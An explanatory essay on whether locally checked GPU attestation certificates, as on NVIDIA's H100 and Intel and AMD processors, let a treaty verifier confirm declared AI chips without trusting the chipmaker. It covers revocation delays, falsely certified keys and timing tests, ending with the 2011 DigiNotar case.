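# Whether offline-checkable certificates remove the need to trust the chipmaker

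## How does a chip prove what it is?

Attestation is a procedure in which a chip produces a signed report on its identity, settings and firmware (the low-level software that runs the chip), so that a remote user can decide whether to rely on the chip. NVIDIA offers attestation on its data-centre GPUs and designed it with cloud customers in mind. Before a hospital sends patient records to a rented GPU in another company's data centre, for example, it wants assurance that it is dealing with a real NVIDIA chip in its protected mode and not a program imitating one.

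States could also use this procedure to verify an agreement on AI. Suppose one state, the prover, declares 100,000 AI chips and promises to run only firmware that both sides have approved. The other state, the verifier, wants to know that all the chips are genuine and run the agreed firmware, but it can't practically take each one apart. The chipmaker designed the chips and controls the keys behind their certificates, and it may well be headquartered in the prover's territory and subject to the prover's courts. If every attestation depends on trusting the chipmaker, it gives the verifier little assurance.

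(Technical documents often use "verifier" for a program. Here the verifier is the party that checks, and the program it runs is the verification software.)

### Keys, signatures and certificates

A key pair consists of two mathematically linked numbers, a secret key and a public key. The owner uses the secret key to sign a message, and anyone with the public key can check the signature. Under NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023), the US government's standard for signatures, the signer signs a short digest of the message, so changing a single character of the message makes the check fail. A successful check shows that someone with the secret key signed the message, but it identifies the owner as the signer only if nobody else has that key.

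In an AI chip, the secret key that is unique to that chip is the device key. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, worked out how this looks in NVIDIA's H100 from patents, driver code and their own experiments, because NVIDIA publishes few specifications. The device key sits in fuses on the silicon, and as far as they could establish only one security processor inside the chip can read it. (Chipmakers have more than one way of creating such a key.)

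The prover hands over 100,000 public keys and asserts that each belongs to a genuine chip. Anybody with a laptop can generate 100,000 key pairs, so somebody has to vouch for these ones with certificates. *PKIX Certificate and CRL Profile* (Cooper, 2008), a basic internet specification for certificates, defines them as data structures, signed by an authority, that bind a public key to a subject. For a chip, the certificate is in effect a short, signed statement that this public key belongs to that GPU.

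The chipmaker doesn't have to sign every such statement with its most important key, the root key. It can use the root key to certify a lower key, and use that key to certify others, until a key near the bottom certifies the device keys. Together, these certificates form a certificate chain. The verification software checks the chain from the chip upwards, using the public key in each certificate to test the signature on the certificate below it. The verifier therefore needs only one public key in advance, instead of 100,000.

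The chain ends at the root certificate, which is signed with the root key itself. That signature proves nothing, since anyone can sign their own certificate. The verifier must get the root public key separately and decide to accept it. Cooper says this decision ultimately determines how much trust a certificate deserves, and warns that an attacker who can replace the stored public key can make false certificates pass.

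A verifier can do these calculations without connecting to the chipmaker. As Cooper points out, certificates can pass through untrusted systems and sit in unsecured storage, because a verifier can check the signature and expiry date without help. However, if the issuer revokes a certificate before it expires, for instance because a key has leaked, the verifier can learn this only from new information the issuer provides.

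### One chip, one check

To check one of the 100,000 chips, the verification software first sends it a long random number, called a nonce, which the chip must include in the report it signs. Without the nonce, the prover could save a good report on Monday, load different firmware on Tuesday and send Monday's report again whenever the verifier asked. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues), the internet engineering community's general description of attestation, explains that if the number in the report matches the number sent, the chip signed the report after the verifier chose the number. Even if the prover had stored a report from every chip every day for ten years, the chance that any of those 365 million reports contained today's 256-bit nonce would be about 1 in 2^228.

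A freshly signed report may not describe the device's current state. Birkholz and colleagues note that a device may have collected the values in a report long before signing them, for example at start-up, and that its state may change right after it signs. To learn what the chip was running last month, a verifier would have needed to request a report during that month, and probably more than one.

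Gu and colleagues found that the H100's report contains 64 records, each with a hash (a short digital fingerprint) of a component, such as a piece of firmware or a configuration. The report also includes data that identify the driver and firmware versions. To sign it, the chip derives an attestation key from its fused secret and measurements of its firmware. The device key signs the certificate for the attestation key rather than the report itself.

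The verification software checks that the challenge came back unchanged and that the signature on the report matches the chip's public key. It also checks the certificate chain, which has five certificates on the H100. The order of these checks is a matter of convenience, and NVIDIA's tool checks the chain before it asks for the report. According to Gu and colleagues, the software discards the root certificate that came with the driver and uses its own copy. Otherwise, a dishonest prover could create a fake root certificate and a full chain of keys under it, and every signature would pass the checks.

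In the last step, the software compares the chip's measurements with the expected values for the driver and firmware versions that the chip reported. NVIDIA publishes these values in a signed file for each release. The chip fails if any measurement doesn't match. This isn't quite enough for a treaty, because a genuine chip with genuine but unapproved firmware would pass. The verifier also has to check that the version is on the agreed list, and it should check the chip's settings. NVIDIA's *GPU Claims*, which lists the individual results of a check, has entries for whether the challenge matched, whether the signature was valid, whether secure boot was on, and whether anyone had enabled the chip's debugging facilities.

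*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) reports that attestation on these newer chips is still a signed measurement that chains up to the manufacturer's root.

The verifier then repeats this check 99,999 times. A treaty verifier has to count the chips, which an ordinary cloud customer might not need to do, so it needs to see 100,000 different device keys. Otherwise one chip could answer for many. Not every attestation scheme allows this. *An Exploratory Study of Attestation Mechanisms for Trusted Execution Environments* (Ménétrey, Göttel and colleagues, 2022) describes an older Intel scheme, EPID, in which a signature identifies only a group of processors, to protect privacy. Without some extra way to link such signatures, the verifier could confirm that it had received 100,000 answers from genuine processors, but not how many processors had sent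 them. NVIDIA's certificates identify individual chips, so the verifier can count them, provided each key belongs to only one chip.

A successful attestation establishes only that somebody who holds a key certified under the chipmaker's root has just signed a set of measurements, and that these match the expected ones. To conclude that a genuine chip is running the agreed firmware, the verifier also needs the key to exist only inside that chip and the chip to measure itself correctly. Cryptography can't guarantee either condition. Birkholz and colleagues say the confidence comes from the verifier's trust in the manufacturer or its hardware, which the verifier expresses by storing the manufacturer's key.

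### Who runs the check

The chipmaker can offer to do all this itself. NVIDIA's cloud-based Remote Attestation Service takes in the evidence from a GPU, compares it with the reference values and returns a signed token with the result. This works rather like a passport: an authority examines a person's papers and issues a document, which a border officer then checks. Birkholz and colleagues use this comparison for one common arrangement, and note that it can fail if the authority can't be reached.

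The alternative is local checking. The verifier collects the report and the chain and runs the verification software on its own machine.

NVIDIA's *Integration Options* rates the security of the online service "Highest" and that of local checking "High". This may be sensible advice for a company that already trusts NVIDIA, since NVIDIA maintains the infrastructure and the customer has less to get wrong. But the ranking seems backwards for a state that suspects the chipmaker, because a "pass" token is only the chipmaker's signed statement. If the service passed a chip that should have failed, a verifier who looked only at the token would not notice. The service also lets NVIDIA observe the inspection, because NVIDIA collects users' IP addresses and the unique identities of the GPUs they check.

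A company can also close its service. On April 2, 2025, Intel shut down its EPID-based online attestation for SGX, a technology that protects small regions of memory in its processors. Intel recommended several replacements, including a certificate-based scheme that it says lets customers build attestation services on their own premises. According to Intel's *An update on 3rd Party Attestation*, large enterprises and service providers had consistently asked to build their own attestation capabilities, though not necessarily because they distrusted Intel.

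With local checking, the verifier can write its own software, or have several teams write it independently and compare the results. It can also save the challenge, the report and the certificates, and repeat the signature checks years later in front of a third state. A token from an online service allows these repeat checks only if the verifier has also saved the underlying evidence.

### The chipmaker's jobs

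Giving the online verdict is only one of the jobs the chipmaker does to make attestation possible. It does some of the others years before the check. A job is a live role if the chipmaker must do it each time the verifier checks a chip. The table sorts the jobs, using NVIDIA's current arrangement as the model.

| Job | When the chipmaker does it | Live role? |
|---|---|---|
| Designing the chip, including the parts that measure firmware and sign reports | Before production | No |
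| Key provisioning: creating the device key, storing it in the chip and getting it certified | During manufacture, once per chip | No |
| Signing certificates for device keys and for the keys above them | Mostly during manufacture, though the power to sign more remains | No |
| Signing firmware, so that chips will run it | At each firmware release | No |
| Publishing expected firmware values | At each release | Partly: NVIDIA's tools fetch the values from its servers during a check |
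| Reporting which certificates it has revoked | Whenever someone asks | Yes |
| Running the online service that gives a verdict | At each check | Yes |

The entry on expected values is a borderline case. The chipmaker computes and signs the values once per release, so a verifier could in principle keep a copy. In practice, NVIDIA's *Attestation using Local Verifier* describes software that does the comparison locally but still gets the expected values and revocation status from NVIDIA's cloud services, so a product described as "local" doesn't always work offline.

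Firmware signing gives the chipmaker a power distinct from attestation. Gu and colleagues explain that the H100's security processors check the signatures on firmware before running it, so the two states can't use firmware they write themselves unless the chipmaker signs it. The verifier can still refuse any version the chipmaker signs after the agreement by leaving it off the agreed list, and that version would then be accepted only if the chip misreported what it was running.

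Some trust is still needed where the right-hand column reads "No". Checking signatures, even carefully and ten years later, does not protect a verifier if somebody copied the device key during manufacture. Flashbots' *ZTEE*, an essay on chip supply chains by a blockchain research organisation, follows a chip from design to attestation and identifies two assumptions as the weakest. Users must assume that the attestation service does not issue false certificates, and that nobody in the supply chain has kept or extracted a copy of the hardware key. The essay adds a further worry, that the designer or the factory (the contract manufacturer that makes the chip) has added hidden circuits, so that the chip does not behave as advertised. A verifier who checks locally no longer has to believe a verdict from the online service, but this leaves the question of which of the chipmaker's other jobs the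 verifier must still take on trust.

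## What does checking certificates locally remove from the chipmaker's hands?

With local checking, the chipmaker no longer gives the verdict. But the verification software still needs the certificates, their revocation status, and a list of the measurements that count as correct. If it gets these from the chipmaker's servers on the day of the check, the chipmaker is still involved in the check.

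NVIDIA's H100 is a good example because Gu and colleagues extracted the actual certificates and reports by intercepting function calls in NVIDIA's driver and verification software.

### The five certificates

The software collects two certificates from the GPU itself and three from the driver, the program through which a computer uses the GPU. From the bottom of the chain to the top, they are:

| Certificate | Where the software gets it | Which key signs it |
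|---|---|---|
| Attestation certificate | The GPU | The chip's own device key |
| Device identity certificate | The GPU | NVIDIA's provisioner key |
| Provisioner certificate | The driver | NVIDIA's model key |
| Model certificate | The driver | NVIDIA's root key |
| Root certificate | The driver, but the software replaces it with a local copy | The root key itself |

Each chip stores its own device identity certificate, which authenticates the chip's device key, so the verifier never has to request it from NVIDIA. The three certificates above it in the chain come with the driver, so they can't be specific to one chip, and a verifier checking 100,000 GPUs of the same model will mostly see the same three.

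The chip makes the attestation certificate without NVIDIA's help. The attestation key depends partly on the firmware, so new firmware means a new key, and the chip signs a new certificate for it. According to NVIDIA's list of claims, its software checks whether the firmware fingerprint in this certificate matches the report.

The root certificate is the only one whose source matters, since the signatures would expose any tampering with the other four. A state can obtain its copy of the root years before an inspection and compare it with the copies that other governments and companies hold. If NVIDIA had given one customer a special root, the copies wouldn't match.

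As the software checks the signatures up the chain, it also queries NVIDIA's revocation service for the status of each certificate.

### Two reference files

The software compares the report's 64 measurement records with expected values. To get those values, it reads the versions of the driver and the VBIOS (the firmware stored on the graphics card that starts the card) from the report and fetches a reference file for each from another NVIDIA server.

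A reference file has a certificate chain separate from the chip's. Gu and colleagues found that the software again adds a local root certificate, checks the chain, and uses the certificate at the bottom to check the file's signature. It then collects the allowed values from the two reference files and compares the report with them. It also checks that the files don't both supply a value for the same record.

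So the verifier relies on NVIDIA's signature in two chains. One supports the claim that the chip is a genuine H100, and the other supports the claim that the reference measurements are right for an H100 with this driver and VBIOS. If NVIDIA published the wrong measurements, a genuine chip could fail the check, and a chip with bad firmware could pass.

The two chains also expire at different times. Intel (2026), whose attestation service can handle NVIDIA GPUs, publishes a sample result for the newer Blackwell chips. In that sample, the certificate chain behind the chip's report is valid until the last day of 9999, while the chains behind the two reference files expire in October and December 2027. Several sets of reference files would therefore expire during a ten-year agreement.

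Expiry needn't be a big problem, because the correct hash of an old firmware version doesn't change. A verifier that checked the file while its certificate was valid can save the values and keep using them, if its software permits this. It should agree with the prover beforehand to accept the saved values, since a prover with something to hide might otherwise cite the expired certificate to dispute them.

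### What NVIDIA's local software still does online

NVIDIA can still influence a "local" check, because the check connects to the revocation service and the reference-value service. Intel's local component for checking NVIDIA GPUs has the same two connections, because it replaces only the request for a verdict.

Checking certificates locally removes one point of failure, the chipmaker's online service. If Intel's service relies on NVIDIA's online verdict for a combined check of processor and GPU, the customer gets no result at all when NVIDIA's service is down. A long delay can have the same effect, because the nonce may expire before the answer arrives.

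Revocation is the more troublesome of the two connections. NVIDIA's *API Documentation* says the service can report a certificate as good, revoked or unknown, and NVIDIA's software treats an unknown certificate as invalid. NVIDIA could therefore make a genuine chip fail at any time by answering "revoked" or "unknown", or let a chip with a leaked key pass by still answering "good". It couldn't use this service to make a bad signature pass, because the verifier's machine checks signatures itself. This is an improvement on the online verdict, where a single dishonest "pass" is enough.

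The request also contains the certificate's serial number, so NVIDIA can follow an inspection chip by chip, even though the verifier works out the results on its own machine. If the chipmaker is in the prover's territory, the prover may be able to find out which chips the inspectors have checked and which they haven't yet.

A chipmaker that runs an attestation service can also restrict who uses it. NVIDIA announced that users would need keys for its attestation services from August 15, 2025, and that it would slow down requests without a valid key. There are ordinary commercial reasons to do this, and NVIDIA said it would offer free access for research and development, but it could also stop issuing keys.

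### Cutting the connection

The current tool for a verifier who wants to work offline is NVIDIA's Attestation SDK, an open-source C++ kit with a command-line program called nvattest. It replaces the Python development kit and the Local GPU Verifier, both of which NVIDIA has deprecated, though many guides still point to the Python software. NVIDIA's *Introduction* to the old verifier also discourages running it by itself in production. NVIDIA last updated the new tool's documentation, *Attestation SDK CLI*, on June 10, 2026.

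The new program checks locally by default. According to NVIDIA's *Command Reference*, it can also save the evidence from a GPU to a file and check it later, if the user supplies the matching nonce. Inspectors could collect evidence inside the prover's data centre, where they might have no connection, and check it at home. The user can also change the addresses of the revocation and reference-value services, so the program could fetch copies of their data from the verifier's own server.

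The reference files are the easier part. NVIDIA's *Configuration Guide* shows how to keep them in a local folder. If the two states have agreed on three driver versions and two VBIOS versions, the verifier needs five files, which it can download once, before the agreement takes effect.

But the guide's complete example sets up the local folder and never passes it to the routine that does the checking, and its revocation client still points to NVIDIA's server. Someone who copies the example could easily believe they were working offline when they weren't. The surest test is to run the code with the network cable unplugged.

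Revocation answers are harder to store because they go out of date. The software can cache an answer, meaning that it saves and reuses it. But NVIDIA's *OCSP Client* explains that the software keeps each answer only until the user's own time limit or the date of the next update given in the answer, whichever comes first. NVIDIA therefore sets the longest time its tool can go without contacting NVIDIA. The sample answer in NVIDIA's API documentation was valid for exactly 24 hours, from September 11 to September 12, 2024, so a user who set a limit of seven days could reuse it for at most one day.

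If answers for individual chips also last a day, a verifier with 100,000 GPUs would need at least 100,000 fresh answers daily, one for each device identity certificate. That load is manageable, at slightly more than one per second, but the problem is that the verifier would depend on getting new answers every day.

NVIDIA's Trust Outpost is a product for isolated sites. NVIDIA's *Customer-Managed Attestation* describes it as an on-premises system that caches reference files and revocation data, and recommends it for places with strict data sovereignty rules or no outside connection. It seems to suit a treaty verifier, but the verifier would first need NVIDIA's agreement to get it. NVIDIA's *Trust Outpost (Optional)* tells customers to confirm that they have a subscription before downloading the program and a bundle of its source code. The source code is valuable because a suspicious state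 could read it, but someone would still have to bring in new revocation data from NVIDIA.

A verifier that writes its own software can avoid all of these limits. It can check the signatures on week-old answers as easily as those on fresh ones, and it can set its own maximum age for answers.

### How old can a revocation list be?

Suppose the verifier loads a new list of revoked certificates every Monday at noon. An hour later, the chipmaker learns that somebody has extracted a chip's device key and revokes the chip's certificate. The verifier won't know until the following Monday, so the chip, or a computer imitating it, can pass verification for almost seven days. If revocations are spread evenly over the week, the average delay is three and a half days. If a courier also needs two days to bring the list to an isolated site, the longest delay is nine days.

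Publishing revocation lists more often reduces the delay in catching revoked chips, but makes inspections depend more on the chipmaker. With daily lists, a revoked chip can pass for no more than a day, but the chipmaker can disrupt inspections by failing to publish for a day. Querying the chipmaker live for every check leaves almost no delay, but lets the chipmaker stop an inspection at any time.

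For a treaty, a delay of up to seven days seems worth accepting, because the chipmaker can only revoke a certificate after somebody notices the problem, which may take much longer than a week. If a key leaks and nobody notices for 60 days, weekly revocation lists extend the exposure from 60 days to at most 67.

A treaty verifier can also save every report from the past week and recheck them all when Monday's list arrives. A chip that wrongly passed on Wednesday would then show up five days late. That delay is acceptable to the verifier, which mostly wants to catch cheating. Rechecking doesn't help the hospital with patient records on a rented GPU. The hospital has to know that the GPU is trustworthy before it sends the records, because it can't get them back.

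The verifier must still check the source of its revocation lists. The IETF, which writes the internet's technical standards, warns that an attacker can present an old but unexpired revocation answer to make a revoked certificate look valid. A prover who delivers the lists would have a strong incentive to deliver outdated ones. The IETF's remedy is to put a fresh nonce in the request. If the revocation service repeats the nonce in its signed answer, the answer must be new. But the service may leave the nonce out, and the method requires a live connection. A verifier that stays offline should fetch the lists through its own channel and set a maximum age for them.

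If the lists stop coming, the verifier could reject every chip once the last list expires, but that gives the chipmaker its off switch back, with a delay of up to seven days. If the verifier keeps using the old list, the chipmaker loses the switch, but the verifier won't learn about keys that leak from then on. The second risk looks smaller when the chipmaker is the party under suspicion, because a chipmaker that wanted to help the prover wouldn't report the prover's leaked keys anyway. The verifier could continue the inspection, mark the results as resting on an old list, and raise the matter with the prover.

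### How Intel and AMD do it

Intel and AMD also issue certificates for their processors that customers can check locally. This matters for GPUs because NVIDIA's protected mode works with a protected virtual machine on an Intel or AMD processor. Intel says checking the GPU alone doesn't provide a complete confidential computing solution. A verifier who relies on this mode therefore has to consider whether to trust a second chipmaker.

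Intel's arrangement lets customers go longer without contacting the chipmaker than NVIDIA's standard tools do. Intel supplies a caching service that it says allows attestation without depending on its own services. The customer stores a certificate for each machine, along with revocation lists and data about which firmware versions are up to date. According to Intel's *Infrastructure Setup*, this supporting data currently expires 30 days after download, compared with 24 hours in NVIDIA's sample. The longer period also means that a revoked processor could pass for up to 30 days. For sites without a direct internet connection, Intel's *PCCS Admin Tool* describes a program that lets an administrator import certificates and refresh the data before it expires.

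AMD also publishes certificates that lead up to its own root. Its *Versioned Chip Endorsement Key (VCEK) Certificate and KDS Interface Specification* (2025) covers how to download the chain and the revocation list. The IETF's *AMD Key Distribution Service* explains that each of AMD's lowest certificates covers one physical processor combined with one set of firmware versions. After a firmware update, an H100 signs a new attestation certificate for itself, but the verifier of an AMD processor needs another certificate from AMD. AMD's specification has a section on fetching these in advance, so an update needn't interrupt the checks, but AMD still has to issue a certificate for each new combination.

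Both companies use revocation lists, which have two advantages for a treaty over asking about certificates one at a time. Everybody can download the same signed file, so two verifiers can compare their copies and notice if the chipmaker gave them different versions. The download also doesn't reveal which chips a verifier is about to check.

The prover can deliver the supporting documents itself. *TrustMee* (Sadri Sinaki, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) describes verification software for Intel and AMD processors that can receive the certificates and other supporting data in the same package as the report, so it needs no network access to check them. Even a dishonest prover can deliver the package, because the software accepts the documents only after checking their signatures and confirming that they match the report. The age limit is still necessary because a stale revocation list would still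 have a valid signature.

### What the chipmaker loses

Suppose the verifier is inspecting 100,000 H100s. It has its own copies of the root certificates, the reference files for the agreed versions and recent revocation data, and it runs its own software. Halfway through the inspection, the prover's government orders NVIDIA to stop cooperating.

Under the online service, the inspection would end that afternoon. With NVIDIA's local software, it could continue until the cached revocation answers expired, which might be the next day. With the fully offline arrangement, the inspectors could check all the remaining chips, because the evidence comes from the chips and everything else they need is already on their machines.

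NVIDIA also can't refuse to check a particular chip, since nobody asks it to, or invent a verdict for one customer. The evidence, certificates and reference values determine the result, so a third state with the same files will get the same result. To cheat at this stage, NVIDIA has to put the lie in a signed document, such as a false reference file. The verifier keeps a copy, and other users may hold a different version. This is much riskier for NVIDIA than having a server send a false "pass" that only one customer sees.

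I think these gains are substantial, but they all limit what the chipmaker can do during or shortly before an inspection. They have much less effect on a chipmaker that has planned ahead.

### What the chipmaker keeps

The H100 runs only firmware that NVIDIA has signed, and no amount of local checking changes that.

*NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (Gu, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) points out that the signature check at start-up can't guarantee that the firmware is free of vulnerabilities or that NVIDIA hasn't revoked it. This is one reason for attestation, which shows the user exactly which firmware version is running.

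NVIDIA still decides which firmware counts as correct, because it publishes the reference values. If it added a hidden function to a new firmware version that let a chip do work without recording it, it could sign the firmware, compute the hashes and put them in the reference file. Every measurement in the report would match, and the chip would pass. The matching hashes would show that the chip is running the file NVIDIA released, but not what the file does. Gu and colleagues note that the firmware for the H100's security processors is closed-source, so outsiders can't read the source code to find out.

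The verifier can defend itself to some extent by freezing the list of approved versions when the agreement begins. The design of the H100 helps here, because new firmware in the early stages of start-up produces a different attestation key and can't quietly go on using the old one. (This relies on the chip's permanent start-up code, which NVIDIA also wrote.)

Freezing the firmware version becomes riskier over time. Two years into the agreement, researchers may find a serious flaw in the approved version, and NVIDIA will release a repaired one. If the verifier rejects the repair, 100,000 chips will keep a publicly known flaw that the prover could exploit. If it accepts the repair, it must again trust NVIDIA about what the new version does. The agreement could sensibly let the verifier read the source code, rebuild the firmware from it, and check whether the hashes match. But NVIDIA would have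 to consent, so checking certificates more carefully can't take this power away from it.

The software built by Sadri Sinaki and colleagues has the same limit. It can't detect false supporting documents from a trusted source that has been compromised, a problem they note affects attestation systems in general. For a chip, the most important of these documents is the device identity certificate. A chipmaker could certify extra keys or undeclared chips, or keep copies of device keys, and every signature in the chain would still be valid.

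The table compares NVIDIA's powers under its online service with those that remain under its local software and in a fully offline check.

| The chipmaker's power | Online service | NVIDIA's local software, with standard settings | Fully offline check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse a check or invent a "pass" | Yes | Can't invent a "pass", but can make a chip fail through the revocation service | No |
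| Halt checks by going offline | Yes, at once | Yes, at once or when cached answers expire | No, if the verifier is willing to use an old revocation list |
| See which chips the verifier is checking | Yes | Yes, from the revocation requests | No |
| Revoke a chip's certificate | Yes, at once | Yes, after a day at most if answers last 24 hours | Yes, but only when the verifier loads the next list |
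| Decide which measurements count as correct | Yes | Yes | Yes for new versions, though the verifier can reject them |
| Decide which firmware the chips will run | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Certify extra keys or undeclared chips, or keep key copies | Yes | Yes | Yes |

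## Can the chipmaker certify keys without chips, or chips nobody declared?

Someone who controls the right signing key at NVIDIA could certify a key for an H100 that doesn't exist. They could generate a key pair on a laptop, pick a serial number that no GPU has, and sign a certificate with a valid chain up to NVIDIA's root. Signing takes about a millisecond, while making a real H100 takes months and one of the world's most advanced factories.

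### Why the check can't tell

The verification software computes a result V(R, c, r), either "pass" or "fail", from the root public key R, the challenge c and the response r. It also uses the expected firmware values and the revocation list, but these don't depend on who sends the response, and a chipmaker that had just made an extra key for the prover wouldn't revoke it.

To produce r, a responder needs a secret key, the certificates for that key, a set of measurements, and c. An H100 gets the measurements by hashing its own firmware. A program on an ordinary server can copy them from an honest H100's report. After that, the chip and the program do the same arithmetic to sign the report.

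The digits may differ, because signing often involves a random number and even a single chip can sign the same message in many ways. But each possible response is as likely to come from the program as from the chip, so

P(pass | the key is in a chip) = P(pass | the same key is in a file).

If the software passes 99.9% of genuine chips, it will also pass 99.9% of these imitations. Using a longer challenge or a million challenges doesn't help. Timing the signature doesn't help much either, because an ordinary server signs in about a millisecond and can wait if a real chip would be slower. Even a verifier with unlimited computing power couldn't find a difference, because r doesn't contain one.

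The prover can't do this alone, because a key it certified itself wouldn't chain to the chipmaker's root. It needs a copy of a genuine key, or help from someone who can issue certificates as the chipmaker.

Research papers on attestation tend to assume the chipmaker is honest about this. *A Holistic Approach for Trustworthy Distributed Systems with WebAssembly and TEEs* (2023), for example, treats Intel as trusted because Intel puts some of the keys into the hardware.

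*CA-less Mutual Co-Signing of Documents over a Unidirectional Visual Channel* (Diikun, 2026) describes how two people can sign a document with their phones so that a third person can check everything offline, against a manufacturer's root stored in advance. Its formal security proof assumes that the attestation check accepts a key only if a genuine phone's security hardware generated it. That seems reasonable for two people signing a contract, but a treaty verifier who suspects the manufacturer would be assuming what it wants to find out.

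The argument depends on the verifier having no other evidence. It fails if the verifier already holds a list of the genuine chips' keys that was fixed before anybody made the extra keys. It also fails if inspectors look at the hardware, or if answering the challenge requires more than a key stored in a file, such as a large amount of computing.

### 10,000 chips go missing

Suppose the verifier knows from sales records that the prover bought 100,000 H100s, so the prover has to declare them all. The prover moves 10,000 of them to a secret site to train a forbidden model. On its government's orders, the chipmaker generates 10,000 key pairs and certifies them. The prover then declares 100,000 public keys, of which 90,000 belong to chips in the declared data centre. The private keys for the other 10,000 are stored in a file on a server.

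During the inspection, the verifier sends 100,000 challenges and receives valid responses from 100,000 different keys, but the halls contain only 90,000 chips. A server signs for the 10,000 missing chips in about ten seconds on one processor core. Every report lists the agreed firmware, and the total matches the sales records. An inspector could find the discrepancy by counting the chips in the halls.

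With extra keys, the hidden chips never have to answer the verifier's challenges, so they can run firmware other than the agreed version, as long as the chipmaker has signed it, and the prover can disconnect the secret site completely. Without extra keys, the hidden chips could still answer challenges over a network using their own genuine keys, because an attestation report doesn't give the chip's location. But they would have to run the agreed firmware whenever the verifier sent a challenge, and the secret site would need a permanent connection to the declared one.

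Extra keys also cost almost nothing to add. A chipmaker willing to certify 10,000 of them could certify 50,000 in under a minute.

### Tests that need a real chip

A key stored in a file is enough to sign a challenge, but not to multiply large matrices at the speed of an H100. The verifier could therefore send a computation along with each key's challenge and set a deadline for the result.

In one version, the verifier sends every key a different random number. The chip expands its number into large matrices and multiplies them in a long series, with each step using the result of the one before. After ten minutes it signs a short digest of the final result. To check the answers, the verifier can repeat 100 of the 100,000 calculations, chosen at random, on a few H100s of its own. If 10,000 of the answers were made up, the chance of missing all of them would be 0.9^100, or about 1 in 38,000.

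The prover would do better to compute the missing answers on the chips it has. This is easy if the verifier tests 1,000 keys at a time, because tens of thousands of idle chips can do the work. The verifier therefore has to test all 100,000 keys at once. Then 90,000 chips have to do the work of 100,000, so a test designed to take exactly ten minutes takes at least 11 minutes and 7 seconds.

This 11% delay might be enough to catch the prover, but chips of the same model vary slightly in speed, and the prover could attribute the delay to poor cooling. If only 1,000 chips were missing, the delay would be about six seconds, hard to distinguish from ordinary variation. The verifier also has to know how fast an honest data centre should be. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a study of how states could check each other's compliance, lists estimating how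 efficiently a given cluster can run a given workload as an open research problem.

The verifier can also test memory by asking each chip to fill its memory with data and then demanding pieces from random positions. An H100 has 80 GB, so a prover missing 10,000 chips would be 800 TB short, but 400 ordinary servers with 2 TB each could hold as much. Memory speed is harder to fake. An H100 can read its entire memory in about 24 milliseconds, several times faster than an ordinary server could read the same amount. The verifier could therefore ask for a fresh digest of the whole contents and allow only a little more than 24 milliseconds.

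If the verifier sent different random data to every chip, it would have to send 8 petabytes, which would take over a week at 100 gigabits per second. It's quicker to send a short random number and let the chip generate the data from it, but then a cheater might store only that number and calculate each piece when the verifier asks for it. To prevent this, calculating a piece has to take longer than the deadline allows.

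The biggest weakness of both tests is that the 10,000 missing chips can do the work from a secret site. They can stop training for ten minutes, compute the answers, and send them to the server that holds the extra keys. If the verifier ran the test without warning once a day, the prover would lose about 0.7% of the secret site's computing time. The prover would also have to keep the site connected, and the verifier could look for that connection. A tight deadline helps a bit more by ruling out distant sites. Light travels about 200 kilometres through optical fibre in a millisecond, so if the deadline leaves two milliseconds for the round trip, chips more than 200 kilometres away can't answer in time, though chips in the next town still can. Inspectors could solve this by disconnecting the declared data centre from outside networks during the test, if the agreement allows it.

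The prover could also substitute better chips. NVIDIA's newer B200 has more than twice the computing power of an H100 for this kind of work, so fewer than 5,000 B200s could do the work of 10,000 H100s. A passed test therefore shows that the prover had access to the equivalent of 100,000 H100s for ten minutes, but not that each key is inside a chip.

Even so, these tests seem worth having, because without them the prover can maintain extra keys for free. The tests force it to keep roughly an H100's worth of hardware on standby for every extra key, which removes much of the advantage of hiding the chips.

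### Who can sign

The example assumed that the chipmaker obeyed an order from its government. That may not be necessary, because the root key isn't the only key that can put a false device into the system.

NVIDIA has published the arrangement for one of its products, the switch trays that connect the GPUs in a rack. Each tray contains a TPM, a small security chip that holds the tray's identity key. NVIDIA's *TPM Certificates* lists four levels of keys:

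| Level | What it is | What NVIDIA discloses about it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Root | An internal NVIDIA service stores and manages it |
| 2 | Intermediate authority for TPM identities | NVIDIA keeps it at its headquarters |
| 3 | Provisioning authority | It certifies devices directly, and each manufacturing facility has several |
| 4 | The tray's own attestation key | Its secret half stays in the TPM |

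The manufacturing facilities routinely certify devices, and anyone who can misuse a level 3 authority can certify an extra key without using the root key or asking headquarters. If one of these facilities is in the prover's territory, the prover may be able to pressure its staff directly, and NVIDIA's management might never know.

A switch tray's TPM comes with a second key, which the TPM's manufacturer certifies. A verifier could in principle demand evidence that both keys are in the same TPM, and someone who wanted to certify a nonexistent tray would then need false certificates from two companies. The H100 allows no such cross-check, because every key above the device key in its certificate chain is NVIDIA's.

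Much less is public about the GPUs. In the H100's chain, the provisioner key seems to have the same role as level 3 in the switch trays, since it signs each chip's device identity certificate. But NVIDIA doesn't appear to have published where the GPU provisioner keys are, how many exist, whether NVIDIA or a contractor operates them, or how many certificates they have signed. NVIDIA's public site for device certificates, Device Identity Services, offers root certificates only for two networking products, BlueField-3 and ConnectX-7, and its front page doesn't mention GPUs.

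The GPUs may not work exactly like the switch trays. But a treaty verifier would need the same table for the GPUs, and would currently have to ask NVIDIA for it.

Having several lower authorities can also limit the damage from a single theft, because NVIDIA can revoke one without affecting the rest. But revoking an authority also invalidates the genuine devices it has certified. If one provisioner had certified 20,000 of the 100,000 chips and a few hundred extra keys, the verifier would have to reject 20,000 real chips or find another way to tell them from the extra keys.

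### False certificates on the web

There seems to be no public record of a chipmaker certifying a key without a chip, but ordinary checks wouldn't have revealed it. The web has used the same kind of certificate for longer. A browser accepts a website because a certificate authority, one of the many organisations whose root keys come with the browser, has vouched for the site's key.

In the summer of 2011, an intruder broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, and issued at least 531 false certificates, including one for Google's websites. DigiNotar noticed the break-in in July and revoked the false certificates it found, but it missed the one for Google and didn't tell the public about the break-in. Someone then used the Google certificate to intercept the traffic of people in Iran. Fox-IT, the Dutch security company that investigated, counted about 300,000 internet addresses that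 had encountered the certificate, more than 99% of them in Iran.

The signature on the certificate was valid, so most browsers accepted it. But Chrome, Google's browser, contained a list of the keys that could be used to sign certificates for Google's sites, and DigiNotar's wasn't on it. In late August, seven weeks after the intruder issued the certificate, a Gmail user in Iran saw a warning in Chrome and asked about it on a Google help forum.

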